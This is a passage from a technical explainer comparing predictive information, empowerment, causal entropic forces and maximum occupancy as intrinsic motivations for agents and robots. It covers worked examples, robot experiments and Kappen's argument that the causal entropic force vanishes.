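The input u = −0.9x cancels the previous state completely, so only fresh noise remains. This is the best policy for keeping x close to zero, and it removes all predictive information. The input u = 0.09x instead makes each deviation last longer (k is now 0.99), so the state varies more and the past predicts the future better. As k approaches 1, predictive information grows without limit, and an agent that maximized it would bring this system to the edge of instability.

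Random pushes raise exerted influence from zero to the full 1.73 bits without lowering predictive information. This is possible because the pushes also increase the variety of states, which offsets the extra influence. Exerted influence and predictive information trade off only when variety is limited, as it is with only two lamps.

Empowerment is 1.73 bits in all four rows because it is the same in every state, as in the linear systems discussed earlier. An agent that maximized empowerment would have no preference among the four policies.

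### Scoring a policy and scoring a situation

Empowerment has a definite value in a single known state, but one-step predictive information is always zero when the present reading is known, because mutual information requires uncertainty about that reading. To be positive, it needs a distribution over present readings. That distribution comes from the agent's behavior over many steps, so predictive information scores a policy in a given world.

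An agent that maximizes predictive information adjusts its policy, the rule that maps its readings to actions, while an agent that maximizes empowerment looks for highly empowered states. Chen and Prokopenko stress that the formula for empowerment leaves the agent's later actions free, whereas predictive information constrains them through a policy. Average empowerment still depends on the policy, because the policy determines how often the agent visits each state. But two policies that produce the same visit frequencies have the same average empowerment, no matter how much their actions differ.

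An agent can use predictive information to choose a plan from a known state, but this changes what the measure rewards. In *Expanding the Active Inference Landscape* (2018), Biehl, Guckelsberger and colleagues write several intrinsic motivations in a common notation. For predictive information, they score a fixed sequence of future actions by the mutual information between the next few sensor readings and the few after those, whereas for empowerment they score the first part of a sequence by the capacity of the actions that come after it.

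In the switch room, an agent that knows the wiring can predict every lamp once it has chosen its presses. The earlier lamps then tell it nothing new about the later ones, so every plan scores zero for predictive information, even strict alternation. If the agent doesn't yet know which button lights which lamp, and both wirings are equally likely, a plan of two presses scores 1 bit, because seeing the first lamp reveals the wiring and lets the agent predict the second. The score drops to zero once the agent has learned the wiring. Empowerment, calculated with the true wiring, is 1 bit both before and after the agent learns it. A lamp that lights at random and then stays lit gives 2 bits of predictive information under any plan, although the agent can't affect it. Used in this way, predictive information favors situations in which early readings resolve uncertainty about later ones.

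Salge and colleagues call empowerment a complement to predictive information and similar measures. They point out that empowerment is not designed to make an agent explore. Under a method based on empowerment, an agent with high empowerment is in a perfectly satisfactory state even if it knows little about the rest of its environment.

### What carries over

The chain rule lets us estimate empowerment from a record of behavior. If the record contains the full state and the actions, we can subtract predictive information from I(S,A;S′) to get the exerted influence, which is a lower bound on average one-step empowerment. The quality of the estimate depends on how varied the actions are. In the switch room, a record of strict alternation gives a lower bound of zero, while a record of random presses gives the true value of 1 bit.

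With finitely many sensor values, one-step predictive information and empowerment also have the same upper bound, the logarithm of the number of values. But a policy that maximizes one generally does not maximize the other, and the two goals may lead to opposite behavior. Zahedi and colleagues chose balancing a pole on a cart as one of their tests because it conflicts with maximizing predictive information. A pole that stands still always gives the same reading, so its predictive information is zero. The empowerment-maximizing controller of the first section, by contrast, keeps the pole upright.

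## What do robots that maximize predictive information do?

Robots that maximize predictive information generally keep moving. A constant sensor reading has no diversity, so the learning rule favors controllers that produce varied readings, provided each reading helps predict the next. An empowerment maximizer moves toward a state with many options and may then hold still. Nobody seems to have published an experiment that runs both objectives on the same robot, and the one direct comparison concerns a model of groups, so most contrasts between the two have to come from calculation.

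### A wheel with one neuron

Some early experiments, published in 2008, used two-wheeled robots with a single artificial neuron driving each wheel. The neuron senses the wheel's present speed s and sets the next one:

s' = tanh(Cs) + noise

The function tanh keeps the speed between −1 and 1, and C is the strength of the feedback. If C is below 1, the wheel slows down until only noise moves it. If C is slightly above 1, the wheel has two stable speeds, one forward and one backward (0.50 and −0.50 for C = 1.1). If C is large, both speeds are so stable that hardly anything can reverse the wheel.

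The learning rule changes C in small steps, each in the direction that increases predictive information. According to *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*, C settles slightly above 1. The wheel then mostly keeps its direction, which makes its speed predictable, but a collision can still reverse it, so the speed also varies. In a chain of such robots, predictive information was highest when the robots cooperated well enough for the whole chain to move around.

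Empowerment could not have guided this learning, because it describes what the robot could do with its controller removed. A wheel at a given speed therefore has the same empowerment for every value of C.

### Chains of robots

*Higher coordination with less control* (Zahedi, Ay and Der, 2009) used a rule that makes no assumptions about the form of the controller. The study simulated chains of one, three or five two-wheeled robots, connected by hinges, in an empty arena eight meters square. The sensors measured only wheel speed, at four levels (slow or fast, forward or backward). Some chains had one controller per robot and others had one per wheel. The controllers could affect each other only through the pull of the hinges. Each run lasted a million steps, or about 28 simulated hours.

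Each controller is a table with the probability of every action a after every reading s. While the robot moves, it also learns how often each reading s' follows each combination of s and a. The rule then makes an action more likely if it scores above average on

F(s,a) = p(s) Σ p(s'|s,a) log₂ [p(s'|s)/p(s')]

An action scores well if it leads to readings that are more common after s than they are overall, so the rule strengthens existing habits. Suppose an agent in the switch room changes buttons six times in ten. After lamp 1, lamp 2 follows with probability 0.6, compared with 0.5 overall, so changing buttons scores 0.13 and repeating scores −0.16. The habit grows until the agent strictly alternates. Similarly, a slight preference for repeating grows into long runs on one button. These two behaviors are very different but have similar predictive information. An agent that changes buttons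 once in a hundred presses has 0.92 bits, and one that strictly alternates has 1 bit.

These robots adjust the probabilities in their tables step by step and use them to choose actions. The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm for empowerment also adjusts probabilities step by step, but the agent uses the result only to score a state.

Predictive information rose in all six set-ups. The table shows the final values for a robot's two wheels together, which Zahedi and colleagues computed from recorded speeds at a finer resolution.

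| Robots in the chain | One controller per robot | One controller per wheel |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.60 bits | 4.01 bits |
| 3 | 1.59 bits | 2.25 bits |
| 5 | 1.70 bits | 2.39 bits |

Separate wheel controllers did better every time, although a single controller for both wheels can do anything two separate ones can. The single controller probably got stuck at a local maximum. When the researchers assembled a single controller from two trained wheel controllers, it kept their high score, and another million steps of learning hardly changed it.

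Shah and Tiomkin criticize information-based objectives because a designer has to choose the variables. The chains illustrate the problem, since calculating predictive information per wheel instead of per robot changed how the same bodies moved. (It also changed the size of the controllers, so the choice of variables may not be the whole explanation.)

The researchers measured exploration by dividing the arena into 400 patches and recording how evenly the middle robot visited them. The chain of five with ten controllers covered the arena fastest, followed by the chain of three with six. The single robot with two controllers had the most predictive information but took much longer, so a higher score did not mean better exploration across different bodies.

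Much of the difference comes from the hinges. In the chain of three, a fast wheel's controller commands the wheel to keep its direction only about 60 percent of the time. But the chain reverses only if most of it does, which Zahedi and colleagues take to require four controllers to switch at once. If they switch independently, the probability is 0.4⁴, or 2.6 percent per step, which is about one reversal every four seconds. A longer chain averages out more of the differences between its controllers' commands.

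### Bodies with many joints

Tables of probabilities become impractical for robots with many joints. A robot with 18 joints and four sensor levels per joint has about 69 billion possible readings. The calculation also assumes that the statistics of the readings become stable, which may never happen if the robot keeps changing its behavior.

Martius, Der and Ay dealt with both problems in *Information driven self-organization of complex robotic behaviors*. Their time-local predictive information is the information between two successive readings when a slightly earlier reading is already known. The robot learns a simple model that predicts the next reading, and the measure depends on how strongly one prediction error affects the next reading. For one sensor and a window of two steps, it is

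I = ½ log₂(1 + L²)

where L is the factor by which a small deviation grows or shrinks in one step. With several sensors, L becomes a matrix. If the errors are independent and equally large in every direction, the formula is ½ log₂ det(I + LLᵀ), with I now the identity matrix.

This has the same form as the information in a linear system whose inputs all have the same fixed energy, with the earlier prediction error in place of the action and the new error as the noise. But the two lead to different behavior because L includes the robot's own controller. The robot can raise this score by reacting more strongly to deviations, whereas empowerment in a linear system does not depend on the controller.

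For the neuron with one wheel, the rule also adjusts a bias h in s' = tanh(Cs + h). It lowers h while the wheel moves forward and raises it while the wheel moves backward. When the robot learns both C and h, C hovers around roughly 1.2. At C = 1.2 and h = 0, the forward speed is 0.66 and the score is 0.27 bits. As h falls, deviations die out more slowly, and the score climbs to 0.5 bits at h = −0.056. At that point the forward speed stops being stable. The wheel reverses to a speed of −0.73, the score drops to 0.19 bits, and h starts to rise.

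The wheel therefore keeps reversing, even without noise. The robot's updates always move toward a higher score, but each update ends the behavior that produced it. If the window were long enough for the statistics to settle, h would converge to zero and the oscillation would stop. The reversals thus come from the short window and fast updates as much as from predictive information.

The first large test used the Armband, a simulated ring with 18 motorized joints. Each joint had its own neuron, which sensed only that joint's position. The ring didn't travel far at any feedback strength when the bias was fixed at zero. With a fast-changing bias, it rolled across the floor, climbed over obstacles and reversed when it hit a wall. It stopped when the researchers switched off the updates.

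In another experiment, a simulated humanoid with 17 joints and a single controller was placed on flat ground, on a bungee cord, on a high bar or in a narrow pit. Each simulation lasted 40 minutes and began from one of three postures. The controllers ended up similar within each setting, whatever the starting posture, and those from the pit differed most from the rest. Over short periods, the joints moved together in a few coordinated patterns. Over longer periods, the humanoid went through many such patterns, some of which returned later. These results show that the body and its surroundings shape the behavior, but the experiment didn't test whether the behavior is useful.

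*Self-Exploration of the Stumpy Robot with Predictive Information Maximization*, by Martius, Jahn and colleagues, first applied the algorithm to a real robot, which had very noisy sensors. *Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) used a similar rule to study how people perceive such a robot, which moved through a range of behaviors as it continuously adapted. Its successor, *Human Perception of Intrinsically Motivated Autonomy in Human-Robot Interaction* (2020), chose predictive information partly because the behavior of simulated robots had appeared playful and exploratory.

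An empowerment maximizer would need a more complete model of the humanoid. Both methods use a forward model, but the predictive-information rule only requires a model of how small deviations develop under the current controller, while empowerment also depends on actions the robot doesn't take. If each of the 17 joints had three possible commands, a single step would offer about 129 million combinations. The linear approximation avoids listing them, but it still requires a model of how every joint affects the outcome. The predictive-information humanoid developed movements that fit the pit. With a suitable model, an empowerment-maximizing humanoid would probably try to leave the pit, because the walls block many movements.

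Shah and Tiomkin's newer objective also favors instability, but it leaves feedback out of the calculation, so the controller can steady the body without lowering the score. Under the predictive-information rule, steadying the robot lowers the score because L includes the controller's corrections. This may be why Shah and Tiomkin's humanoid learned to stand while the one driven by predictive information kept moving.

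### The problem of useless cycles

A robot can maximize one-step predictive information by repeating a useless cycle. With k possible sensor readings, the maximum is log₂ k bits, and a fixed cycle through all k readings reaches it.

The single robot with one controller per wheel came close to such a cycle. While it drove straight, its wheels alternated between slow and fast at nearly every step. A fast wheel always slowed down, and a slow wheel sped up again 95 percent of the time. The other 5 percent allowed changes of direction. If all four speeds are equally common and a slow wheel that doesn't speed up has only one possible next speed, this gives 1.86 bits per wheel, close to the 1.80 bits that Zahedi and colleagues measured. A wheel that held one speed in each direction and occasionally reversed would have less than 1 bit. About half the score therefore came from alternating between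 speeds, which did not help the robot explore.

Maximizing one-step empowerment would probably remove the flutter. In one step, a fast wheel can only stay fast or slow down, so it has 1 bit of empowerment. If a slow wheel can speed up, stay slow or reverse, it has 1.58 bits. The agent would then keep the wheel slow, and if it also kept the wheel turning in the same direction, predictive information would be zero.

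Martius, Der and Ay's partial reply is that the time-local rule destabilizes whatever pattern the robot is in. The humanoid's changing movements support this. But the wheel with one neuron still ends up in a cycle of reversals, and the Armband rolls back and forth between two walls in a pattern the paper describes as cyclic. The rule prevents a robot from standing still, but lasting variety seems to require a complicated body or environment.

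Agents with intrinsic objectives other than predictive information can also stop exploring and settle into stable patterns, as Belikov (2026) discusses in *Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*. Belikov proposes experiments with limited resources, in which an agent can't sustain such a pattern forever. Scarcity might end the pattern, but the pressure to do something useful would then come from the environment rather than the objective.

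### Does it help with a task?

*The use of information theory in evolutionary biology* (2011) distinguishes two claims that are easy to confuse. Predictive information should rise as a robot learns to behave appropriately, and experiments with evolved robots have found this. It doesn't follow that maximizing it leads to appropriate behavior. (The review includes the information between motor commands and the next reading under the same name, so part of its evidence concerns something closer to exerted influence.)

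Experiments that combined predictive information with a task have had mixed results. In a 2006 study by Prokopenko and colleagues, a snake-like robot evolved more robust locomotion when its fitness score included predictive information than when the score measured only distance. In a 2013 paper, Zahedi and colleagues added one-step predictive information to the reward for three tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, walking on six legs, and a harder task with a complex body and a changing environment. They advise against this combination in general. It greatly sped up learning only on hard tasks, where it also reduced final performance.

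*Information Theoretically Aided Reinforcement Learning for Embodied Agents* (2016) describes another study that multiplied the two scores instead of adding them and also found no substantial benefit from predictive information, so adding them may not explain the poor results. A possible compromise is to use predictive information early in training and then remove it, because its demand for variety eventually conflicts with keeping a pole steady or a gait regular.

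### Groups near a critical point

Chen and Prokopenko asked what would happen if a group adjusted how strongly its members influence each other so as to maximize one of these quantities. Their group is the Ising lattice of the earlier sections, with 2,500 magnets as agents. They tried coupling strengths from 0 to 2, a range that includes the critical strength of about 0.44, and ran 100 simulations for each.

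| Quantity | Best coupling under the Glauber rule | Best coupling under the Metropolis rule |
|---|---|---|
| One-step predictive information | Near the critical strength | Close to zero |
| Average one-step empowerment | Well above the critical strength | Well above the critical strength |

Maximizing predictive information thus keeps a group's members changeable, while maximizing empowerment aligns them. At a coupling strength of 1, a fully aligned magnet has an empowerment of 1 bit, but the Glauber rule flips it only about once in 3,000 opportunities, so its influence is almost never used.

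Chen and Prokopenko argue that their results reflect the measures themselves and not this particular model. That is plausible for empowerment, whose curve is the same under both flip rules, but less convincing for predictive information, whose peak depends on the rule. The 2008 robots also had the most predictive information near a critical point, but the parameter was each wheel's feedback on itself, not the strength of its connection to its neighbors. The lattice is also in equilibrium, while flocks and robot swarms constantly use energy, so their peaks could lie elsewhere.

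## What is a causal entropic force, and does the theory explain the reported behavior?

A causal entropic force pushes a system toward states from which its future paths are more varied. In *Causal Entropic Forces*, Wissner-Gross and Freer (2013) presented it as a possible physical link between intelligence and entropy. In their simulations, simple objects balanced a pole, used a tool and cooperated. However, Kappen (2013) argued in *Comment: Causal entropic forces* that the force as defined is zero in systems of this kind. If so, something other than path entropy moved the objects.

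### From arrangements to paths

A stretched rubber band pulls back mainly because its long molecules have many more crumpled arrangements than straight ones, so random motion tends to crumple them. Physicists call this pull an entropic force. It equals the temperature times the entropy gradient, the rate at which entropy rises as the state changes.

Wissner-Gross and Freer count future paths instead of present arrangements. For a system in state x, the path entropy is

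S(x) = −k Σ p(path | x) ln p(path | x)

The sum covers every path of duration τ that starts at x (for continuous motion it becomes an integral). Boltzmann's constant k converts the result to physical units; the examples below leave it out and use bits. The causal entropic force is

F(x) = T_c × gradient of S(x)

The horizon τ sets how far ahead the calculation looks, and T_c, the "causal path temperature", sets how strongly the system responds.

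The randomness in these paths comes from a heat bath that gives the objects small random pushes, not from an agent's choices. If random button presses stand in for the heat bath in the test rooms, the path entropy of the lamps is 1 bit per step in the two switch rooms, 2 bits in the random room and 0 bits in the dead room.

A computer can estimate the force by simulating random paths from the present state. For this purpose Wissner-Gross and Freer derive the formula

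F = −(2T_c/T_r) Σ f₀ p ln p

where f₀ is the first random push on a path, p is the path's probability and T_r is the temperature of the heat bath. Each path contributes its first push, weighted by −p ln p. The idea is that pushes in a direction that opens up diverse futures will outweigh the others.

Wissner-Gross and Freer name three cases in which the force vanishes: a horizon of zero, a fully deterministic world, and dynamics that are the same at every location. They avoid the last case by confining their systems to a bounded region.

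### Four demonstrations

In the simplest simulation, the force pushed a particle to the center of a two-dimensional box. Wissner-Gross and Freer explain that the center is farthest from the walls, so random motion that starts there can follow the most diverse paths.

In the second simulation, the force acted on a cart with a pole hanging from it. The cart swung the pole up and kept it upright. According to the paper, more paths are accessible when the pole is upright because swinging it to any other angle takes less energy. A pole that kept circling would also pass through every angle, but its momentum would always point the same way.

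The other two simulations imitated tests of animal intelligence. In the tool puzzle, a large disc stands for the animal and a small disc for an object inside a tube that the large disc can't enter. A second small disc, the tool, lies outside the tube. The large disc knocked the tool into the tube, which freed the object, and then pushed the object around.

In the cooperation puzzle, two discs occupy separate compartments, each with a handle at one end of a shared string. If the discs push their handles down together, the string brings a target disc within reach, but pushing separately has much less effect. Their starting positions differ, so one disc can pull the string away from the other if they don't coordinate. Wissner-Gross and Freer applied a separate force to each disc. The two discs lined up, pushed down together and retrieved the target.

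Such behavior appeared in all four systems when two conditions held. The energy scale of the forcing had to exceed the system's own, such as the energy needed to lift the hanging pole. The horizon had to be longer than the system's natural time scale, such as the time the pole takes to swing through a semicircle.

### Why the force should be zero

Kappen's argument applies to any first-order Markov process, in which the next state depends only on the present state and fresh noise. The probability of a path is then the product of the probabilities of its steps. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, so path entropy is a sum of one-step entropies:

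S(x₀) = s(x₀) + E[s(x₁)] + … + E[s(x_T₋₁)]

Here s(x) is the uncertainty about the next state when the present state is x, and E is an average over the states the system may have reached by that time.

In the simulated systems, each step consists of a deterministic movement plus Gaussian noise. Gravity and other forces shift the center of the Gaussian but don't change its width. Its entropy, ½ log₂(2πe × variance), depends only on the variance. If the variance is the same everywhere, each step has the same entropy s, and a path of T steps has entropy T × s from every starting state. Path entropy then has no gradient, so the force is zero.

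Someone who sees the whole path can work out every random push that produced it, so the path is exactly as uncertain as the pushes, wherever the system starts.

The sampling formula gives the same answer. With constant noise, a path's probability depends only on the sizes of its random pushes. Every path that begins with a push to the right therefore has an equally probable counterpart that begins with an equal push to the left and has the same later pushes, so their contributions cancel.

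The puck on uneven ice shows how path entropy differs from the variety of outcomes. Suppose random pushes with variance 1 change the puck's velocity at each of three steps.

| Starting place | Entropy of the whole path | Entropy of the final position and velocity | Entropy of the final velocity alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the dome | 6.14 bits | 5.29 bits | 3.09 bits |
| Flat ice | 6.14 bits | 5.39 bits | 2.84 bits |
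| Bottom of the bowl | 6.14 bits | 5.52 bits | 2.63 bits |

The slope affects where the puck is likely to end up, but not the entropy of the path. The two measures of the final state do depend on where the puck starts, but they rank the starting places in opposite orders. An agent that maximized "future entropy" could therefore climb the dome, settle in the bowl or have no preference, depending on which entropy it calculated.

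Empowerment is also the same in every state of a linear system, but Kappen's result covers nonlinear systems too, including the cart and pole. *The free energy principle made simpler but not too simple* (2022) starts from different assumptions and concludes, as Kappen does, that the size of the random fluctuations determines the entropy of the paths for a given initial state. The maximum occupancy principle also sums one-step entropies, as Kiefer sets out, but its sum includes the entropy of the agent's own actions.

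Kappen also considers continuous time, where the definition fails. Shorter steps have less noise, and the entropy of a continuous variable falls without limit as its distribution narrows. For a particle whose noise variance grows by 1 each second, the path entropy over one second is 3.9 bits when the second is divided into ten steps, −127 bits with a hundred and −2,936 bits with a thousand.

The usual remedy is to measure the KL divergence from a reference process with the same noise but different forces. This divergence can be finite and vary between states, so its gradient could provide a force. But the result depends on the reference, which Wissner-Gross and Freer don't specify. If the reference is the system itself, the divergence is zero everywhere. If it is the same system without gravity, the divergence depends on how strongly gravity acts along the path.

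### Three ways out

Kappen discusses three conditions under which path entropy can depend on the starting state. None of them matches the published description of the simulations.

| Condition | Demonstrations it might explain | What the simulations used |
|---|---|---|
| Noise that varies from place to place | Any of the four, if the noise were strongest in the right places | Noise of constant size |
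| Walls that absorb whatever hits them | Particle in a box | Elastic collisions |
| Variables left out of the path | Tool use and cooperation | Paths that include every variable |

Noise that varied from place to place would pull a system toward the noisiest places. Quadrupling the variance adds 1 bit to the entropy of each step. This would explain the particle in a box only if the noise were strongest at the center, and the cart and pole only if it were strongest when the pole is upright.

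The effect of walls depends on what happens at a collision. One example is a corridor of five cells in which a coin toss moves a particle one cell left or right at each step. The table gives the path entropy over four steps.

| Rule at the walls | Start in an end cell | Start next to an end cell | Start in the middle |
|---|---|---|---|
| A particle that hits a wall bounces back into its cell | 4 bits | 4 bits | 4 bits |
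| A particle that reaches an end cell stays there | 0 bits | 2.25 bits | 3 bits |
| Only paths that never hit a wall count, all equally likely | 2.58 bits | 3.17 bits | 3.58 bits |

The second and third rules would push the particle toward the middle, but the first would not. Kappen says that Wissner-Gross and Freer explicitly state that collisions in all their examples are elastic. He argues that an elastic collision leaves the entropy unchanged because it only replaces part of a path with its mirror image.

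That argument depends on whether the path records velocity. A particle may reach a point near a wall either directly or after a bounce. If the path records velocity, the two cases look different and no information is lost. If it records only position, they can look the same, and a step that starts at the wall can lose up to 1 bit of entropy. Path entropy would then be lower near the walls, which would push the particle toward the center. Wissner-Gross and Freer define paths by both position and momentum, which rules out this explanation unless their program left out the momentum.

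The box is thus an example of Kappen's third condition, in which the path leaves out part of the state. The remaining variables may not form a first-order Markov process, in which case the sum of one-step entropies no longer applies. Kappen suggests this could explain the tool and cooperation puzzles.

In the tool puzzle, only the large disc receives random pushes. Its path and the starting positions determine what the other discs do, so freeing the object adds nothing to the entropy of the full path. If the path recorded only the object's position, the path's entropy would be zero while the object was stuck and could rise once the large disc could push it. A force based on this partial entropy could favor freeing the object. However, Wissner-Gross and Freer state that they measure path diversity over all the system's degrees of freedom, not just the forced ones.

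### What may have moved the objects

Wissner-Gross and Freer don't appear to have published a reply to Kappen. A likely explanation for their results is how they implemented the definition in a computer program. A few hundred simulated paths of a hundred steps each will practically never coincide, so a program can't estimate a path's probability by counting repetitions. It needs a rule for how much of the space of possible paths each simulated path represents, and this rule can introduce a force that isn't in the definition.

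Hornischer, Herminghaus and Mazza (2019), in *Structural transition in the collective behavior of cognitive agents*, show how this can happen. They simplify Wissner-Gross and Freer's derivation and apply it to groups of up to 800 disc-shaped agents. Their simulated paths have constant noise and elastic collisions, the conditions under which Kappen's force is zero. But they measure the room that a path represents by the average squared distance of its points from their mean position, rather than using path probabilities. A stretched-out path therefore counts for more than a compact one.

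The five-cell corridor shows the effect of this substitution. From the second cell, a particle can follow four two-step paths, each with probability 1/4, so the true force is zero. The average squared distance is 2/3 for the path that goes right twice and 2/9 for the other three, which turn back or run into the left wall. The method of Hornischer and colleagues multiplies the direction of each path's first step by the logarithm of that path's average squared distance. The average over the four paths is 0.27 to the right, so the particle moves away from the wall.

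Under this force, agents stayed scattered at random when their simulated paths extended less than one body diameter. They formed short chains at about three diameters and honeycomb-like cells at about ten. These patterns are evidence about agents that seek room to move, but not about agents that maximize path entropy.

In the code project *causal-entropic-forces* (2017), the programmer dyth tried to reproduce the original particle-in-a-box example. Dyth estimated the probability density of whole paths and used it in the algorithm from the paper's supplement. The particle did not move to the center, and dyth did not know why. Kappen's result predicts this failure, although a programming error could also have caused it.

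An earlier version by dyth used only the density of the paths' end points. Its force pointed the wrong way, moving the particle toward the most likely end points, whereas an entropic force should favor unusual ones. *Notes On Entropic Forcing* describes a similar method with a minus sign, which steers the particle away from common outcomes, and the particle settles at the center. The reported behavior is therefore easy to obtain from the spread of end points, even though the entropy of whole paths does not explain it.

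Other researchers and programmers have used the name for methods that count futures. In *AutonomousAgents*, a program by Fishberg, Wong and Huver, an agent in a maze simulates what could follow a left or right turn and chooses the turn that leads to the larger number of acceptable outcomes. *The entropic basis of collective behaviour* assigns equal probability to all available paths, as in the last row of the corridor table. Path entropy is then the logarithm of the number of paths, so it can vary between states even when the size of the physical noise is the same in each.

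Tiomkin, Nemenman and colleagues swung up a pendulum with a "kicked" version of causal entropic forcing. That version maximizes a channel capacity rather than path entropy, so their result doesn't support the original theory either.

In a separate comment, *Comment on Phys. Rev. Lett. 110, 168702 (2013)*, Canessa (2013) argues that the main equations had already appeared in a paper he published in 2004, and lists the two sets side by side. The equations look alike, but his probabilities describe the states of an elastic body rather than paths into the future. The comparison doesn't affect whether the force is zero.

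### Does intelligence follow from such a force?

Wissner-Gross and Freer suggest that their force could underlie a general, perhaps universal, model of adaptive behavior. Gizmodo's *How Skynet Might Emerge From Simple Physics* reported the idea as a conjecture that all intelligent behavior comes from trying to keep one's future freedom of action.

Gary Marcus and Ernest Davis, writing in *The New Yorker* in 2013, called the physics make-believe, because gas particles don't gather in the middle of a box and no law of nature makes an unaided cart balance a pole. Ball (2013), in *Stuck in the middle again*, defended the paper on this point, arguing that physicists often learn by asking what would happen under an invented rule. In another post, Ball notes that Wissner-Gross and Freer simply imposed the force on their particles, but suggested that natural selection might favor objects that behave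 this way.

Treating the force as an invented rule answers the complaint about physics but weakens the claim that intelligence emerges from a simple physical process. To calculate the force, a program must simulate many possible futures with a model of the discs, the tube and the string. An animal in the same test has to learn how these objects behave, but the program was given the model from the start. The discs may therefore look clever largely because the program predicts accurately, which could serve almost any goal.

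Marcus and Davis also object that the examples are handpicked. An ape offered a grape or a cucumber takes the grape; it doesn't wait forever to keep both options. People who marry deliberately give up options, and that isn't necessarily unintelligent. One could reply that eating or marrying opens up other options later, but then the theory needs a new account of what counts as an option in each case. Wissner-Gross and Freer had similar flexibility in setting up their puzzles. In the cooperation puzzle, they chose the masses and drag so that pulling together worked much better than pulling alone.

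Organized behavior also isn't enough to show that agents look ahead. *Entropically Driven Agents* (Andrecut, 2025) simulates agents that move randomly on a grid and stop while they touch at least two others. They consider no future paths, yet they form long chains. A connected cluster spans the grid once agents fill about 46 percent of it, compared with about 59 percent for agents placed at random.

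A promotional video for Entropica, Wissner-Gross's start-up, presented the method as an artificial intelligence that could trade stocks and reproduce complex human behavior. Ball was not convinced by the video, which gave little indication of how the system worked, and he could not tell whether the system had made real money or only done well in a simple simulation.

The evolutionary argument is more plausible as a case for keeping useful options open. A gazelle that avoids dead ends has more ways to escape a lion, but this advantage depends on the gazelle being able to choose among them. Path entropy also includes random variation that the gazelle can't control. If noise varied from place to place, a gazelle that maximized path entropy might head for ground where it kept losing its footing.

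## Does maximizing future entropy keep the same options open as empowerment?

Researchers describe both empowerment and path entropy as ways of keeping options open. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) calls the principle behind causal entropic forces very similar to empowerment, although thermodynamics motivates it rather than evolution and psychology. The two quantities are equal in some worlds but lead to opposite choices in others, because entropy also includes variation that the agent cannot control.

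### Subtracting the noise

Empowerment is the largest difference between two entropies that any distribution over actions achieves:

E = max over p(a) of [H(S) − H(S|A)]

An agent that maximizes future entropy leaves out the second term, the variety that the actions don't explain.

Of the four test rooms, an entropy maximizer picks the random one, where the lamp has 2 bits of entropy but the agent has no empowerment. It also has no preference between the two switch rooms, although noise nearly halves empowerment in one of them. Adding lamps to the random room would make it even more attractive to this agent without giving the agent any control.

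Tiomkin and colleagues make the same distinction, pointing out that empowerment measures how much of a system's spread the agent can actively produce, not how widely the system spreads by passive diffusion.

### When the two agree

Future entropy equals empowerment if four conditions hold. The table shows a case in which each one fails.

| Condition | Example in which it fails | Future entropy | Empowerment |
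|---|---|---|---|
| The world is deterministic | The random room | 2 bits | 0 bits |
| The agent's choices are the only source of variation | A switch room where someone else presses the buttons at random | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The agent observes the whole path | Two corridors that lead to the same courtyard, with a sensor that reports only the final position | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| The action distribution is the best one | A hundred buttons, of which 99 light lamp 1 and one lights lamp 2, pressed with equal probability | 0.08 bits | 1 bit |

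When all four hold, the actions determine the path, so H(path|A) is zero and only the entropy of the path remains. This entropy is greatest when every reachable path is equally likely. The agent can make them equally likely by choosing one action sequence for each path and using these sequences equally often. Both quantities then equal the logarithm of the number of reachable paths.

On the open grid, an agent with five actions can follow 25 paths in two steps (4.64 bits). Standard empowerment counts only the 13 cells where these paths end (3.70 bits). In the corner of a large room, where some moves run into a wall, there are 11 paths (3.46 bits) and 6 end cells (2.58 bits). An agent maximizing either measure would leave the corner.

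*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* defines empowerment over the whole trajectory and gives it an upper limit of the horizon times the logarithm of the number of actions. The open grid reaches this limit because every action leads to a different cell. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) describes channel capacity as essentially a count of the different next states. Channel capacity is the logarithm of that count in a deterministic world, but not in the random room.

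If the world is noisy but every action in every state leaves the same uncertainty about the outcome, the subtraction removes the same amount everywhere. The two quantities then have different values but rank the states in the same order, provided the agent uses the best action distribution for each. Many simulated mazes meet all four conditions. The original causal entropic force doesn't, because its variation comes from a heat bath, not an agent.

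### The "kicked" variant

Like empowerment, the version of causal entropic forcing that Tiomkin and colleagues tested on a pendulum subtracts the entropy that remains once the action is known. Its score is the channel capacity from a single action to the whole trajectory that follows, so later random variation doesn't raise the score. They describe the agent as maximizing susceptibility, meaning how strongly the trajectory responds to the action.

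The capacity of a single push is still ½ log₂(1 + ρ²P/σ²), but ρ² is now the sum of the squared effects of the push on every later reading. On flat ice, a push of 1 changes the puck's position and velocity by (0, 1) after one step, (1, 1) after two and (2, 1) after three. The squares add up to 8, compared with 9.25 on the dome and 7.25 in the bowl. The table compares the three-step values for an energy of 10 and a noise variance of 1 in each reading. For path entropy, random pushes replace the agent, as in the previous section.

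| Place | Path entropy | "Kicked" variant | Standard empowerment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the dome | 6.14 bits | 3.27 bits | 3.75 bits |
| Flat ice | 6.14 bits | 3.17 bits | 3.79 bits |
| Bottom of the bowl | 6.14 bits | 3.10 bits | 3.89 bits |

Path entropy gives the agent no reason to prefer any of these places, which is consistent with Kappen's objection to the original force. The kicked variant favors the dome at every energy because a single push can use only one pattern, and the dome amplifies it most. Standard empowerment includes all three pushes and favors the bowl at this energy.

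The generalized empowerment of Tiomkin and colleagues has adjustable time windows, but it always subtracts the variation that the actions don't explain. In a noisy world, no choice of windows reproduces the causal entropic force that Wissner-Gross and Freer published. The claim to generalize earlier theories therefore covers a corrected version of causal entropic forcing, not the original.

### The maximum occupancy principle

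Ramírez-Ruiz, Grytskyy and colleagues (2024), in *Complex behavior from intrinsic motivation to occupy future action-state path space*, propose that agents try to occupy as many paths of actions and states as possible. They call this the maximum occupancy principle. The value of a state s is

V(s) = E Σ γᵗ [α H(A|sₜ) + β H(S′|sₜ, aₜ)]

Here H(A|sₜ) is the entropy of the agent's choice of action in state sₜ, and H(S′|sₜ, aₜ) is the uncertainty about the next state once the state and action are known. The weights α > 0 and β ≥ 0 set how much each entropy counts. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, gives the near future more weight than the distant future.

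Entropy is provably the only measure of occupancy that gives rarer paths more weight, changes smoothly with probability, and makes the occupancy of a path the sum of the occupancies of its steps. Because of this last property, an agent can calculate the value of a state from the values of the states that follow it. Empowerment doesn't add up across steps in this way. On the open grid, it is 2.32 bits for one step but only 3.70 bits for two, because different routes lead to the same cell.

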